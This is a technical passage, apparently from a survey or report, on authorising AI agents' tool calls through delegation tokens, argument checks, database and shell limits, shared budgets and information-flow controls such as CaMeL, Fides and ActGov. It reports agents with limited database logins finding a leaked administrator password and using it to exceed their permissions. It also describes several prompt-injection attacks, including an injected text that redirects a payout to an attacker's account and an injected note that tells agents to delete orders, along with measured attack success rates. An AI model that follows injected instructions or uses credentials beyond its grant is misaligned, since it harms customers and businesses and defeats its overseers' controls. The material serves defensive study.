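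In MCP's version of the confused deputy problem, an attacker bypasses the approval screen. Some MCP servers connect many applications to a third company, such as a cloud storage firm, under a single shared identity. When a user first approves access, the storage firm may leave a cookie in her browser as a record of her consent. An attacker then registers a malicious application with the MCP server and sends her a link. When she opens it, the storage firm finds the cookie and skips the approval screen, and the attacker gains access to her files. MCP therefore requires these servers to ask for the user's consent separately for each application.

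These rules establish who the user is and which service the token is for, but leave much of what the token allows unspecified. OAuth expresses permissions as short labels called scopes, such as "files:read". A scope like "refund:write" would cover both the kettle and order 3908. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user permits an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, and the system reduces this to a credential for sending mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly, but would also accept it for a message to Bob.

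An MCP server may determine which labels it requires from the arguments of each request, which allows finer control. But the protocol does not define what the labels mean, and its security guide lists relying on them without further checks on the server as a common mistake. A token's permissions also tend to widen during a task rather than narrow. When an agent needs a new permission partway through, the specification has it request the new labels together with the ones it requested before, which spares the user repeated approvals.

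Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says that the July changes mostly clarify how to apply established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. Companies probably notice the gap in delegation most. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) describes an open request for MCP to support explicitly exchanging a user's token for one that lets a service act on her behalf, and says that companies are improvising in the meantime. SlashID, a security vendor that sells products in this area, argues in *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* that four gaps remain even when a company's own identity provider manages consent and every token is valid.

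Governments have not settled the matter either. In February, NIST asked the public how to handle delegation in "on behalf of" cases and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, in the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). OpenID Foundation (2026) members told NIST that agents need fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. NIST plans a demonstration project that will start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help a shop that receives calls from a stranger's shopping assistant.

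### Second agents, absent users and shared chats

The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South) includes use cases in which agents delegate to other agents, work while the user is away, or serve several users at once. Each case makes it harder to tell who the principal is.

Suppose the support agent hands the broken kettle to a claims agent, which asks the courier for compensation. If the support agent forwards the customer's full token, the claims agent can do anything she can. If the claims agent relies only on its own account, it has the same problem as Tymshare's compiler. It is better to issue a new token that covers only this parcel and identifies both the customer and the agent acting for her. RFC 8693, an OAuth extension for exchanging tokens, supports tokens that name both. The shop should also decide separately whether one agent may contact another and whether to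 allow what it then requests. SAGA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, separates these decisions.

When an agent works for an absent user, the main problem is the delay between the user losing her authority and the agent losing it. For example, an employee asks an agent to process 200 warranty refunds overnight, and the shop dismisses her that evening. Her access token may last an hour, but the agent can hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. Once the shop has closed her account, the authorization server can refuse the next renewal. But if the gateway checks only signatures and expiry times, the agent can keep issuing refunds in her name for up to an hour, until the current access token expires. Shorter tokens reduce this delay, and a gateway that checks with the identity provider on every call can almost remove it. If the agent used a general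 service account instead, closing her account would not affect its access, and it would keep issuing refunds all night.

All of this depends on the shop closing the account promptly. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, could do the same for agents' identities. The customers are still owed their refunds, but someone who still works at the shop should decide to continue the job, and the agent should then resume with that person's token.

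Shared chats are the hardest of these cases because the model reads everyone's messages as one continuous text. Suppose a trainee who may refund up to $100 and the support manager are in a staff chat with an agent whose account allows refunds up to $1,000. The trainee asks for a $900 refund. The model's report of who asked is no more reliable than a customer tier written into an argument, since the trainee can type "the manager wants this one done". Both of them signed in, so the application can identify who wrote each message and attach the author's token to the resulting call. But the author's token doesn't establish approval for a call that depends on several messages, since the manager may have typed "yes, fine" about something else.

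The manager should approve the exact $900 refund under her own login, outside the conversation. SUDP, another design Zhou and Zhang describe, ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation, and the program that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches that description.

In a shared chat, lookups need a stricter rule than refunds, because everyone can read the answer. The safe rule is for the agent to look up only what everyone in the chat is allowed to see. If a manager wants a customer's payment history and a trainee in the chat is not allowed to see it, the manager has to ask in a separate chat. Booth and colleagues raise the related question of whether users are authorised to see a response that an agent has assembled from several sources.

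## Scope checks on tools, arguments and amounts

After the shop establishes whose authority a call draws on, it still has to decide what that person may ask for. It can limit which tools the agent calls, which values go into the arguments, and how much money is involved. For example, the support agent might be allowed to issue refunds but not change prices, and each refund might have to go to the card that paid for the order and be under $500.

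Most agent software at best limits which tools an agent can call, and leaves checks on argument values and amounts to application developers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a typical agent that has the same access to every tool, whether or not its task requires it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent system with only four permissions for sandboxed tools, one of which allows reading files in the workspace.

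### Why a list of tools does not authorize a call

Capability gating means deciding in advance which tools an agent can call. Per-call authorization means deciding, for each call, whether the principal may use those argument values at that time. Software that has only capability gating usually also checks the arguments against a schema, which can be mistaken for per-call authorization.

Suppose the shop also sells goods for outside merchants, and its agent has a tool that changes the bank account a merchant is paid into. In an example from Mellafe Zuvic, the merchant's account is acct_MERCHANT_001, and injected text leads the model to propose acct_ATTACKER_999 instead. The tool is on the agent's list because merchants sometimes change banks. The attacker's account number is well formed, so the call also passes the schema check. If the application runs the call, it lets the model supply both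 the request and the authority for it, which makes the application a confused deputy.

A developer could write a schema that accepts only listed accounts. That would stop the attacker, but the schema would then be an authorization rule, and someone would have to keep it correct for every merchant.

### What three toolkits do by default

In June 2026, independent security researcher Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of the public source code of three toolkits. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The researcher examined whether each toolkit checks a call's argument values against a policy before running the tool and refuses the call if they violate it. All three gate tools by default, but none authorizes argument values per call.

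LangChain finds the tool that matches the name in the model's message, generally checks the shape of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but they can't rely on a callback's return value to block it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If no tool matches the name, LlamaIndex returns that information to the model and does not treat the mismatch as a security event.

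Stripe's toolkit restricts an agent through a list of permitted actions and the permissions of its API key, the credential a program uses to reach Stripe. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, anyone with a full secret key can do anything in the account, while a restricted key carries only chosen permissions. These permissions, which Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists by type of request, can stop an agent from sending payouts but can't approve one payout and refuse another. For permitted actions, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied.

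To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant system with real LangChain tools and fed it a fixed model output containing the attacker's account. LangChain's normal code changed the payout account.

These are defaults, and developers can add the missing check. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an optional component that compares each tool call with a configurable policy and can pause for a person's decision. LangChain also lets developers put their own rules around tool calls. In LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop*, the tool's author writes the confirmation step into the tool. Mellafe Zuvic reports no specific vulnerability in any of the toolkits, and the audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may have its own checks. But a developer who connects a payment tool using the simplest setup will have no check on where the money goes.

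Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the Model Context Protocol has no built-in step for checking policy before a tool call runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that some of OpenAI's guardrails run only for the first or last agent in a chain, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

### One payout through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and uses no language model. Suppose the shop's agent proposes this payout:

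```
{"name": "send_payout",
 "arguments": {"account": "acct_MERCHANT_001", "amount": 480}}
```

The shop's policy for send_payout lists one permitted account, acct_MERCHANT_001, and sets a ceiling of $500. ScopeGate takes the call through five stages.

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for send_payout in the policy and finds it. It would refuse a tool that the policy doesn't list, including a misspelled version of a real one.
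2. **Authorization.** It compares the account with the permitted list. This account passes, but acct_ATTACKER_999 would fail here.
3. **Money ceiling.** It confirms that 480 is a finite number between 0 and 500.
4. **Idempotency.** It looks for an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a payment service recognise a retry and avoid paying twice. The key has to come from the application. If the policy requires a key and there isn't one, ScopeGate refuses the call.
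5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows the call only because it has passed every other stage. An error at any point would also have led to a refusal.

The policy must come from outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy entry that derives from a model's output, even one written before the agent starts work. Injected text can then change the account in the proposed call, but not the list that ScopeGate checks the account against.

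The shop still has to write a complete policy, because the authorization stage checks only the arguments that the policy restricts. If send_payout also accepts a currency and the policy doesn't mention it, a payout of 480 passes whether it is in dollars or Kuwaiti dinars, which are worth about three times as much. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so limiting the total across several payouts requires a record of earlier calls.

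A fixed list works well for a merchant with one bank account but badly for refunds. Order 3908 is a real order, so it would appear on any list of the shop's orders. The list has to contain only the logged-in customer's orders. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a narrower permission, derived from the user's task, that fixes the exact value of each sensitive argument and works only once. An agent with permission to refund $45 on order 4471 could not use it to refund order 3908 or to refund the kettle twice.

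### What the tests show

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared bad calls, which included altered tool names, wrong data types and strange amounts. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack it for 40 rounds and told the model why each refused call had been refused. The model attempted unauthorized calls in 29 rounds, and none succeeded. Nine rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced legitimate ones, which ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test with two other models, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

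These zeros are unsurprising, because a program that allows only one account will refuse every other account, however clever the attacker is. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) says that unauthorized executions were zero "by construction" under its own external check, so it also reports how often the models attempted the forbidden call. GPT-5.1 attempted it in every trial, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

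The 48 bad calls mainly test for bugs in ScopeGate's code. One person wrote both the code and the tests, and the payments were simulated. The ten legitimate calls are weak evidence that ScopeGate won't block honest customers. A check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6 percent of the time.

The case for having such a check is stronger. Mellafe Zuvic also summarises tests of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 19 percent of the time on average, and 12 cheaper models of the kind a company might choose for heavy traffic attempted it 60 percent of the time. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which attempted it every time, to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did. The injected texts all came from one author, so the rates may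 not carry over to other attacks, but a shop that picks a cheap model for its support chat should expect some bad tool calls.

### The payment that was not a number

The tests did find one real bug, the NaN payment that got past the ceiling in an early version of ScopeGate. Refusing calls on any error would not have stopped that payment, because comparing NaN with 500 returns false without raising an error. To fail closed, a check must also define which values are acceptable and refuse all others, including those nobody thought of. ScopeGate's corrected check also refuses negative amounts, which an upper limit alone would allow, and the values true and false, which some programming languages treat as 1 and 0.

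### KAIJU and the impact of a call

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, take a different approach. In their system a language model plans the tool calls, and a separate layer runs them. That layer limits scope in three ways:

- The planner sees only the tools in scope, so it is unlikely to propose others.
- If the plan names another tool anyway, because the model invented it or injected text supplied it, the scheduler rejects it.
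- Each tool in scope can have a cap on its impact, which is 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting.

The tool's author declares its impact, which can depend on the arguments. Whoever starts the task also sets a ceiling, which KAIJU calls intent. A call can run only if

*I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*),

where *I* is the impact of tool *t* with arguments *p*, *σ* is the ceiling for the task and *c* is the cap for that tool. In the paper's example, a user working at level 1 asks to delete a file. Deletion has an impact of 2, so KAIJU refuses. Similarly, if the shop ran its nightly sales report at level 0, the agent could read orders but couldn't issue a refund, whatever text it found in them.

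Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can also either hide a tool or restrict its use. A rule that denies a tool by name hides it from the model, while a rule that denies certain uses leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls.

Impact levels don't separate a $45 refund from a $4,500 one, since both are writes, unless the tool's author makes the impact depend on the amount. For decisions about particular accounts or orders, KAIJU sends the call to an outside service for approval and refuses it if the service doesn't respond. The shop would have to build that service, which would work much like ScopeGate's authorization stage. Guerin and Guerin tested speed and task completion but not attacks, so there is no measurement of how well these limits withstand them.

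### Tools that run any database statement

Scoping by tool name assumes that the name describes what the tool does. A tool called process_refund issues refunds, but a tool called run_sql runs any statement in SQL, the standard database language. It can look up one order or delete them all, and in both cases its only argument is a piece of text.

The simplest answer is to replace run_sql with narrower functions, such as one that looks up an order by number. Analysts and administrators often need more freedom, so the check has to examine the SQL statement itself. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) defines a role's scope as a set of allowed combinations of table, column and operation. The support agent might be allowed to read the amount column of the orders table but not update it.

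A program can identify which tables and columns an SQL statement uses by parsing it, which means breaking it down according to SQL's grammar. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) puts a parser between the agent and the database, so the check doesn't rely on the agent to declare what it is reading. The approach was tested on only nine round trips, and the paper expresses reservations about views (saved queries) and stored procedures (saved programs), which a statement can call by name.

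The database can also enforce permissions itself if the agent's login has limited rights. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives this as one reason SQL is easier to confine than a general programming language.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much limited logins help. They gave small language models a tool that ran statements against an invented shop's data on nine database systems, and counted the trials in which protected records were permanently lost. On Valkey, the agents destroyed original records in 11.1 percent of trials with the default login and in none with the limited login. On PostgreSQL, they did so in 4.9 percent of trials with either login.

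The difference came from which commands the logins allowed. Nearly all the losses on Valkey came from commands that empty a whole database, which the limited login blocked. On PostgreSQL, the limited login stopped agents from dropping tables but, in line with the vendor's guidance, still let them delete rows. About half of the PostgreSQL losses came from a support note with an injected instruction to delete every cancelled order, which the agents had permission to do. A support agent has no obvious reason to delete orders, so a shop could withhold that permission too.

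Kaya and colleagues also ran 22 scripted mistakes, without a model, against limited logins and against a denylist, which blocks statements that match forbidden patterns. Neither stopped a cleanup meant for test data from running on the real data, because the statements were ordinary deletions that the login allowed. A separate login that reached only the test data would have stopped it. The denylist did better than the limited logins against bulk updates, but the same people wrote both the denylist and the mistakes, and they published working ways to bypass it.

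A limited login also helps only if the agent can't get a better one. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with limited logins saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own login didn't allow. These were small models, and stronger ones may behave differently, but no password should be anywhere an agent can read it.

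### Shell commands

Coding agents constantly use a shell, a text interface for running programs and managing files. Shell commands are harder to check than database queries because a command can start other programs, which can read files and contact servers not named in the command.

Pattern matching is the usual first attempt, and KAIJU uses it to judge the impact of shell commands. Anthropic warns that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "are fragile", because the same program can be run in a form that the pattern doesn't match. For limits that have to hold, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* explains that Claude Code checks permission rules before a tool runs, while the sandbox's limits apply whatever the command does and also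 cover any programs it starts.

A sandbox with fixed limits can't distinguish a good use of a permitted resource from a bad one. Fetching a public web page is usually harmless, but it leaks data if the address contains a customer's card number. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Microsoft, therefore checks a command's effects while it runs. It records which files and servers the command has read from and uses that record to decide what the command may change or send. File changes go into a temporary layer, which Flowsh applies or discards once the command has finished. Network requests can't be undone, so Flowsh checks each one before sending it.

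Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three sandboxes on 17 office tasks and the 89 shell tasks in Terminal-Bench, running each task three times. They also ran 19 prompt injection attacks, assuming that the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the injected text. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

| Protection | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
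|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

The standard sandbox completed more office tasks than Flowsh. All its failures came from three runs of one attack, which changed a settings file that the sandbox didn't protect. When the researchers added a simulated approver that always decided correctly, Flowsh completed 88.2 percent of the office tasks and asked for approval about once per completed task. Each shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds with Flowsh, compared with 61 to 78 with the lax sandbox.

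That delay is probably worth accepting for a coding agent. The shop's support agent needs only an order lookup and a refund function, so the shop can avoid the problem by not giving it a shell.

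## Context checks on circumstances, history and the source of data

A refund call can come from the right customer, use a permitted tool and stay under the limit, and still be wrong. The shop may have already refunded the item, or the order number may have come from a stranger's damage report. A context check needs a source for facts like these, and a fact is only as trustworthy as whoever can change it.

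| Kind of fact | Example in the shop | Who can change it | What a check can use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified claims and clocks | The customer's identifier in her signed token, today's date | The identity provider, the shop's own servers | Deciding whether to allow the call |
| Records of earlier calls | Refunds already paid on order 4471 | The software that runs the calls | Deciding, if the record is complete and current |
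| The conversation | "My kettle arrived smashed" | The customer | Establishing what she wants, but not what she is entitled to |
| Retrieved material | The damage report, a note on an order | Whoever wrote it, possibly an outsider | Filling in details |
| The model's own arguments | The amount and date in the call | The model, and anyone whose text it has read | Nothing, until something else confirms them |

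The shop's 90-day rule has a weakness because the model supplies the order date as an argument. If the model wrote November 3 instead of August 3 for the coffee machine, the policy engine would count 28 days instead of 120, and only the amount would stop the refund. The shop should look up the date in its own records.

### Evidence and authority

In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send an approved summary to the contact at a partner company. A trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, but a document the agent has retrieved contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant to where the summary should go, but the directory only supplies a detail the user left open. Copying in Bob would disclose the summary to someone the user never allowed to receive it.

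Zhou and Zhang's principle is that context may inform a decision without granting authority. The agent needs good evidence to settle a detail within an existing permission, but widening the permission requires the agreement of someone entitled to widen it. The directory can't grant authority either. If Alice's entry also included the line "send her the payroll file", that line would have no more authority than the request about Bob.

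A system has to check a source's authority even when it limits the format of the source's answer. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains almost no information, but a "yes" can lead to the release of a confidential document, so the system has to establish that the source is allowed to approve releases. A user can grant some authority in advance, for example by letting the agent follow a manager's task list within a fixed range of actions.

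Summaries make this harder. If a manager writes "fine to refund order 4471" and a customer adds that a friend's order broke too, the agent might summarize both as "refunds approved for damaged orders". Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original evidence, so a later check can establish who approved what. In their view, keeping those links when a model merges several sources is an open problem.

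### Ten refunds of $490

Ten refunds of $490 each pass the shop's $500 rule, and together they cost $4,900. Cedar keeps no memory of earlier requests, so other software has to supply the running total. If a customer has already received *S* dollars and the shop's limit for her is *L*, a new refund of *a* dollars should pass only if

*S* + *a* ≤ *L*.

With a limit of $1,000, two refunds of $490 pass and the third fails, because it would bring the total to $1,470.

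This works until two agents act at once. Suppose the customer has received $490 and two agents each propose another $490. Both read the same total, calculate $980, and pay. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example of an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each limited to one item, and they buy two in total without either exceeding its own limit.

The remedy is to compare the total with the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step. In a database, that can be a single statement:

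```
UPDATE refund_budget
SET used = used + 490
WHERE customer = '7731' AND used + 490 <= 1000;
```

The first agent's statement raises the total from 490 to 980. The second agent's statement then changes nothing because 980 + 490 is more than 1,000, so the check refuses the call. In the purchasing example, the first agent reserves the only permitted item, leaving none for the second.

Showing agents a running total may not be enough to keep them within a limit. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested this with teams of three agents that shared an allowance of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them the live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. When the surrounding software refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20, and the teams made about as much progress on the task. The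 software guaranteed that stop, so the more useful result is how often teams exceeded the limit even when they could see the count.

An earlier version of Heng's guard made no difference because it counted the wrong thing. Teams ran 22 to 67 commands while it was on. A shop would make the same mistake if it capped an agent's refunds but let it issue unlimited store credit.

A shop can also divide the limit in advance. Heng gave one agent 14 commands and another 6, and no run overspent, but one agent can't use what another has left over. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that divides budgets whenever one agent hands work to another, by subtracting the second agent's allowance from the first's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could give another an allowance of minus $100 and end up with $100 more. ScopeGate's NaN bug had the same cause.

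### Facts that change before the call runs

Suppose the agent looks up order 4471 and finds no refund. While the model is writing its refund call, a clerk refunds the order by hand, and the agent's call then refunds the customer a second time. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the software relies on a fact that may have changed since it checked.

Agents are prone to this flaw because they often look something up and act on it in separate steps. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and judged that 56 could go wrong in this way. Combining the lookup and the action into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks. With all three of their defences, the share of runs with such a flaw fell from 12 to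 8 percent.

The gap can also occur within a single click, when a web page changes after an agent has chosen a button but before the agent clicks it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies this problem. According to a review of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), it affects ten open-source browser agents and many real websites.

A shorter gap between the check and the action helps, but another program can still change a record in 0.07 seconds. Checking again at the moment of action is safer. Databases can give each record a version number that goes up with every change. If the agent read version 7 of the order, its call includes that number, and the refund function proceeds only if the order is still at version 7. Heng points out that the check has to cover everything that influenced the call, including a quote the agent read five turns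 earlier. It is hard to rule out the influence of anything a language model has read, so the list of things to check can get long.

An approval can also become outdated. For example, a manager may approve a $900 refund at noon, and the customer may withdraw half the claim at two. The approval should record which version of the claim the manager saw, and the guardrail should compare that version with the current one before the agent pays the refund. Zhou and Zhang likewise recommend recording which version of a permission authorised each operation.

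Some changes happen after a call has succeeded, when there is no further call to check. In one of Heng's tests, based on a simulated telecom help desk, a change the agent had made was undone without notice. Agents with checks only at call time treated the task as finished and scored 0.07 out of 1. When the software detected the reversal and alerted the agent, the agent redid the change in all 15 episodes.

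### Timeouts and revoked permission

Suppose the shop's agent sends the $45 refund and gets no reply. The payment service may have paid and lost the reply, or it may never have received the request. A retry with the same idempotency key is safe if the service supports such keys.

However, Zhou and Zhang note that an agent can respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or switching tools instead of repeating the same request. It might offer $45 in store credit, or send two refunds of $22.50, and the payment service would treat these as new operations. The shop can reduce the risk by tying the key to the claim rather than to the call, and by capping the total value it returns on each order in any form.

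Suppose the shop withdraws the agent's permission while the reply is still missing. This blocks a retry, but it doesn't cancel the original request or reveal whether the customer got her money. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping the $45 reserved, keeping a record of the request and the permission behind it, and asking the payment service what happened. Releasing the $45 too early could let another agent spend it again, while never releasing it could block legitimate refunds.

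*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that reserves the maximum computing budget an operation could use before starting it. The system releases the reservation if the operation certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is ambiguous and there is no better measurement. This rule is also sensible for a refund limit, provided someone corrects the record once the actual outcome is known.

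How much a shop can recover depends on whether the outside service can cancel a pending request or report its status. A customer might return a mistaken refund, but nobody can recall a confidential file that the agent has already emailed.

### Tracking where values came from

Software can catch an order number that came from the damage report only if it keeps a record of where each value came from.

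*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.

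Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels. A typical policy allows a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

Applied simply, this would block the kettle refund too. Once the model has read the damage report, any part of its next call might reflect the report, so the whole call becomes untrusted. Fides avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the main model:

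1. The agent fetches the damage report. The software stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model asks a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, whether the report describes a broken kettle.
3. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, and the software labels the answer as untrusted but limited to those two values.
4. The main model reads the answer and proposes a refund on the order the customer picked.
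5. The policy engine allows the refund if the shop's policy accepts a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source for this purpose.

The line about order 3908 can still cause a wrong "yes", but it can't supply an order number. The shop should accept such an answer as evidence of damage but not as a manager's approval, for the reason Zhou and Zhang give.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, goes further and fixes the plan in advance. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, a privileged model writes a short program from the user's request before it has seen any untrusted material. For the kettle, the program might be:

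```
order = get_selected_order()
report = read_attachment()
broken = ask_quarantined_model("Is the item broken?", report)
if broken:
    process_refund(order.id, order.price, order.date)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. The damage report can affect whether the program reaches its last line, but it can't add a new line. If the program took an order number from the report, the number's tag would list the report as a source, and a policy on process_refund could block the call.

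### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They also tested an ordinary agent with the same label checks but no hidden variables. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test, after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
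|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Fides, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy was meant to stop some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

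CaMeL reduces task completion less with more recent models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks that an agent delegates to four others. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the model had to commit to a program before seeing the data, and the program couldn't add a step if a lookup showed that the task needed one.

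They also found a vulnerability when CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the record as untrusted and ignored the instruction. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

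The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planner. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by an additional 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so this test provides little evidence of how much protection the newest models gain. The interpreter can miss some indirect influences. If untrusted data determines whether the program changes a value, and the program leaves it unchanged, the value may keep a trusted label.

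CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks rules that span several steps. CaMeL checks each call when it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule such as "close every ticket you open". CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible paths and checks them all before any tool runs. One rule forbids a payment at any step on any path if its recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path breaks a rule, the software shows the path to the model, which can repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT also rejects some safe plans.

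*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents another approach, a system called Prudentia that gives the planner the policies and labels so that it can choose a plan that needs fewer human approvals.

### ActGov: a model finds the facts and fixed rules decide

CaMeL is a poor fit for jobs in which the agent has to adapt to what it finds. ActGov lets the agent change its plan freely and checks each call as it comes. In the design that Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe, software first turns the call and its circumstances into a short list of facts with fixed possible values. There are three kinds:

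- Ordinary code computes facts such as whether the task permits this tool, or whether the agent has already made a payment.
- A language model supplies facts that require reading, such as whether an argument came from the user or from injected text. It has to choose from a fixed list of answers.
- Code combines these into further facts, such as whether the target of the action matches the task.

Fixed rules then determine how the call is handled. Some limit the agent to the tools and resources the task needs, and others ban certain actions in every task, such as sending data out in response to injected instructions. A third set covers doubtful cases, for example by requiring approval when the model made up an argument. For the refund on order 3908, the facts might be "tool permitted" and "order number from injected content", and a rule would block the call.

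A language model also drafts the rules before deployment, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks. A solver called Z3 then checks whether the rules would break a stated security requirement under any possible combination of facts. If they would, the model revises them. An administrator reviews the result, and the rules stay fixed while the agent runs.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks require agents to use instructions from third parties. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Progent limits tool calls through rules on tools and arguments.

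| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ActGov clearly outperforms CaMeL on AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks. However, the researchers had adapted CaMeL to their own test setup, and its performance depends on the setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of what each tool returns before CaMeL performed reasonably.

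The ActGov rules were also developed on tasks from the same benchmark used to test them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, the agent completed only 10.0 percent of tasks. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4 percent. No attack succeeded in either case, but a company that added a new line of business would probably have to rebuild its rules or accept many refusals.

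The model that supplies the facts is a weak point. If injected text led it to report falsely that the customer had asked for order 3908, the fixed rules would produce the wrong decision, and Z3 couldn't detect the error because it checks only the rules. CaMeL and Fides are safer in this respect because ordinary software tracks the source of each value.

### What gets lost when a policy becomes a credential

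A correct decision can still fail if another service carries it out with less information. In the earlier mail example, the user allowed sending one summary to Alice, but the credential allowed sending any mail to anyone.

Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a formula:

*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

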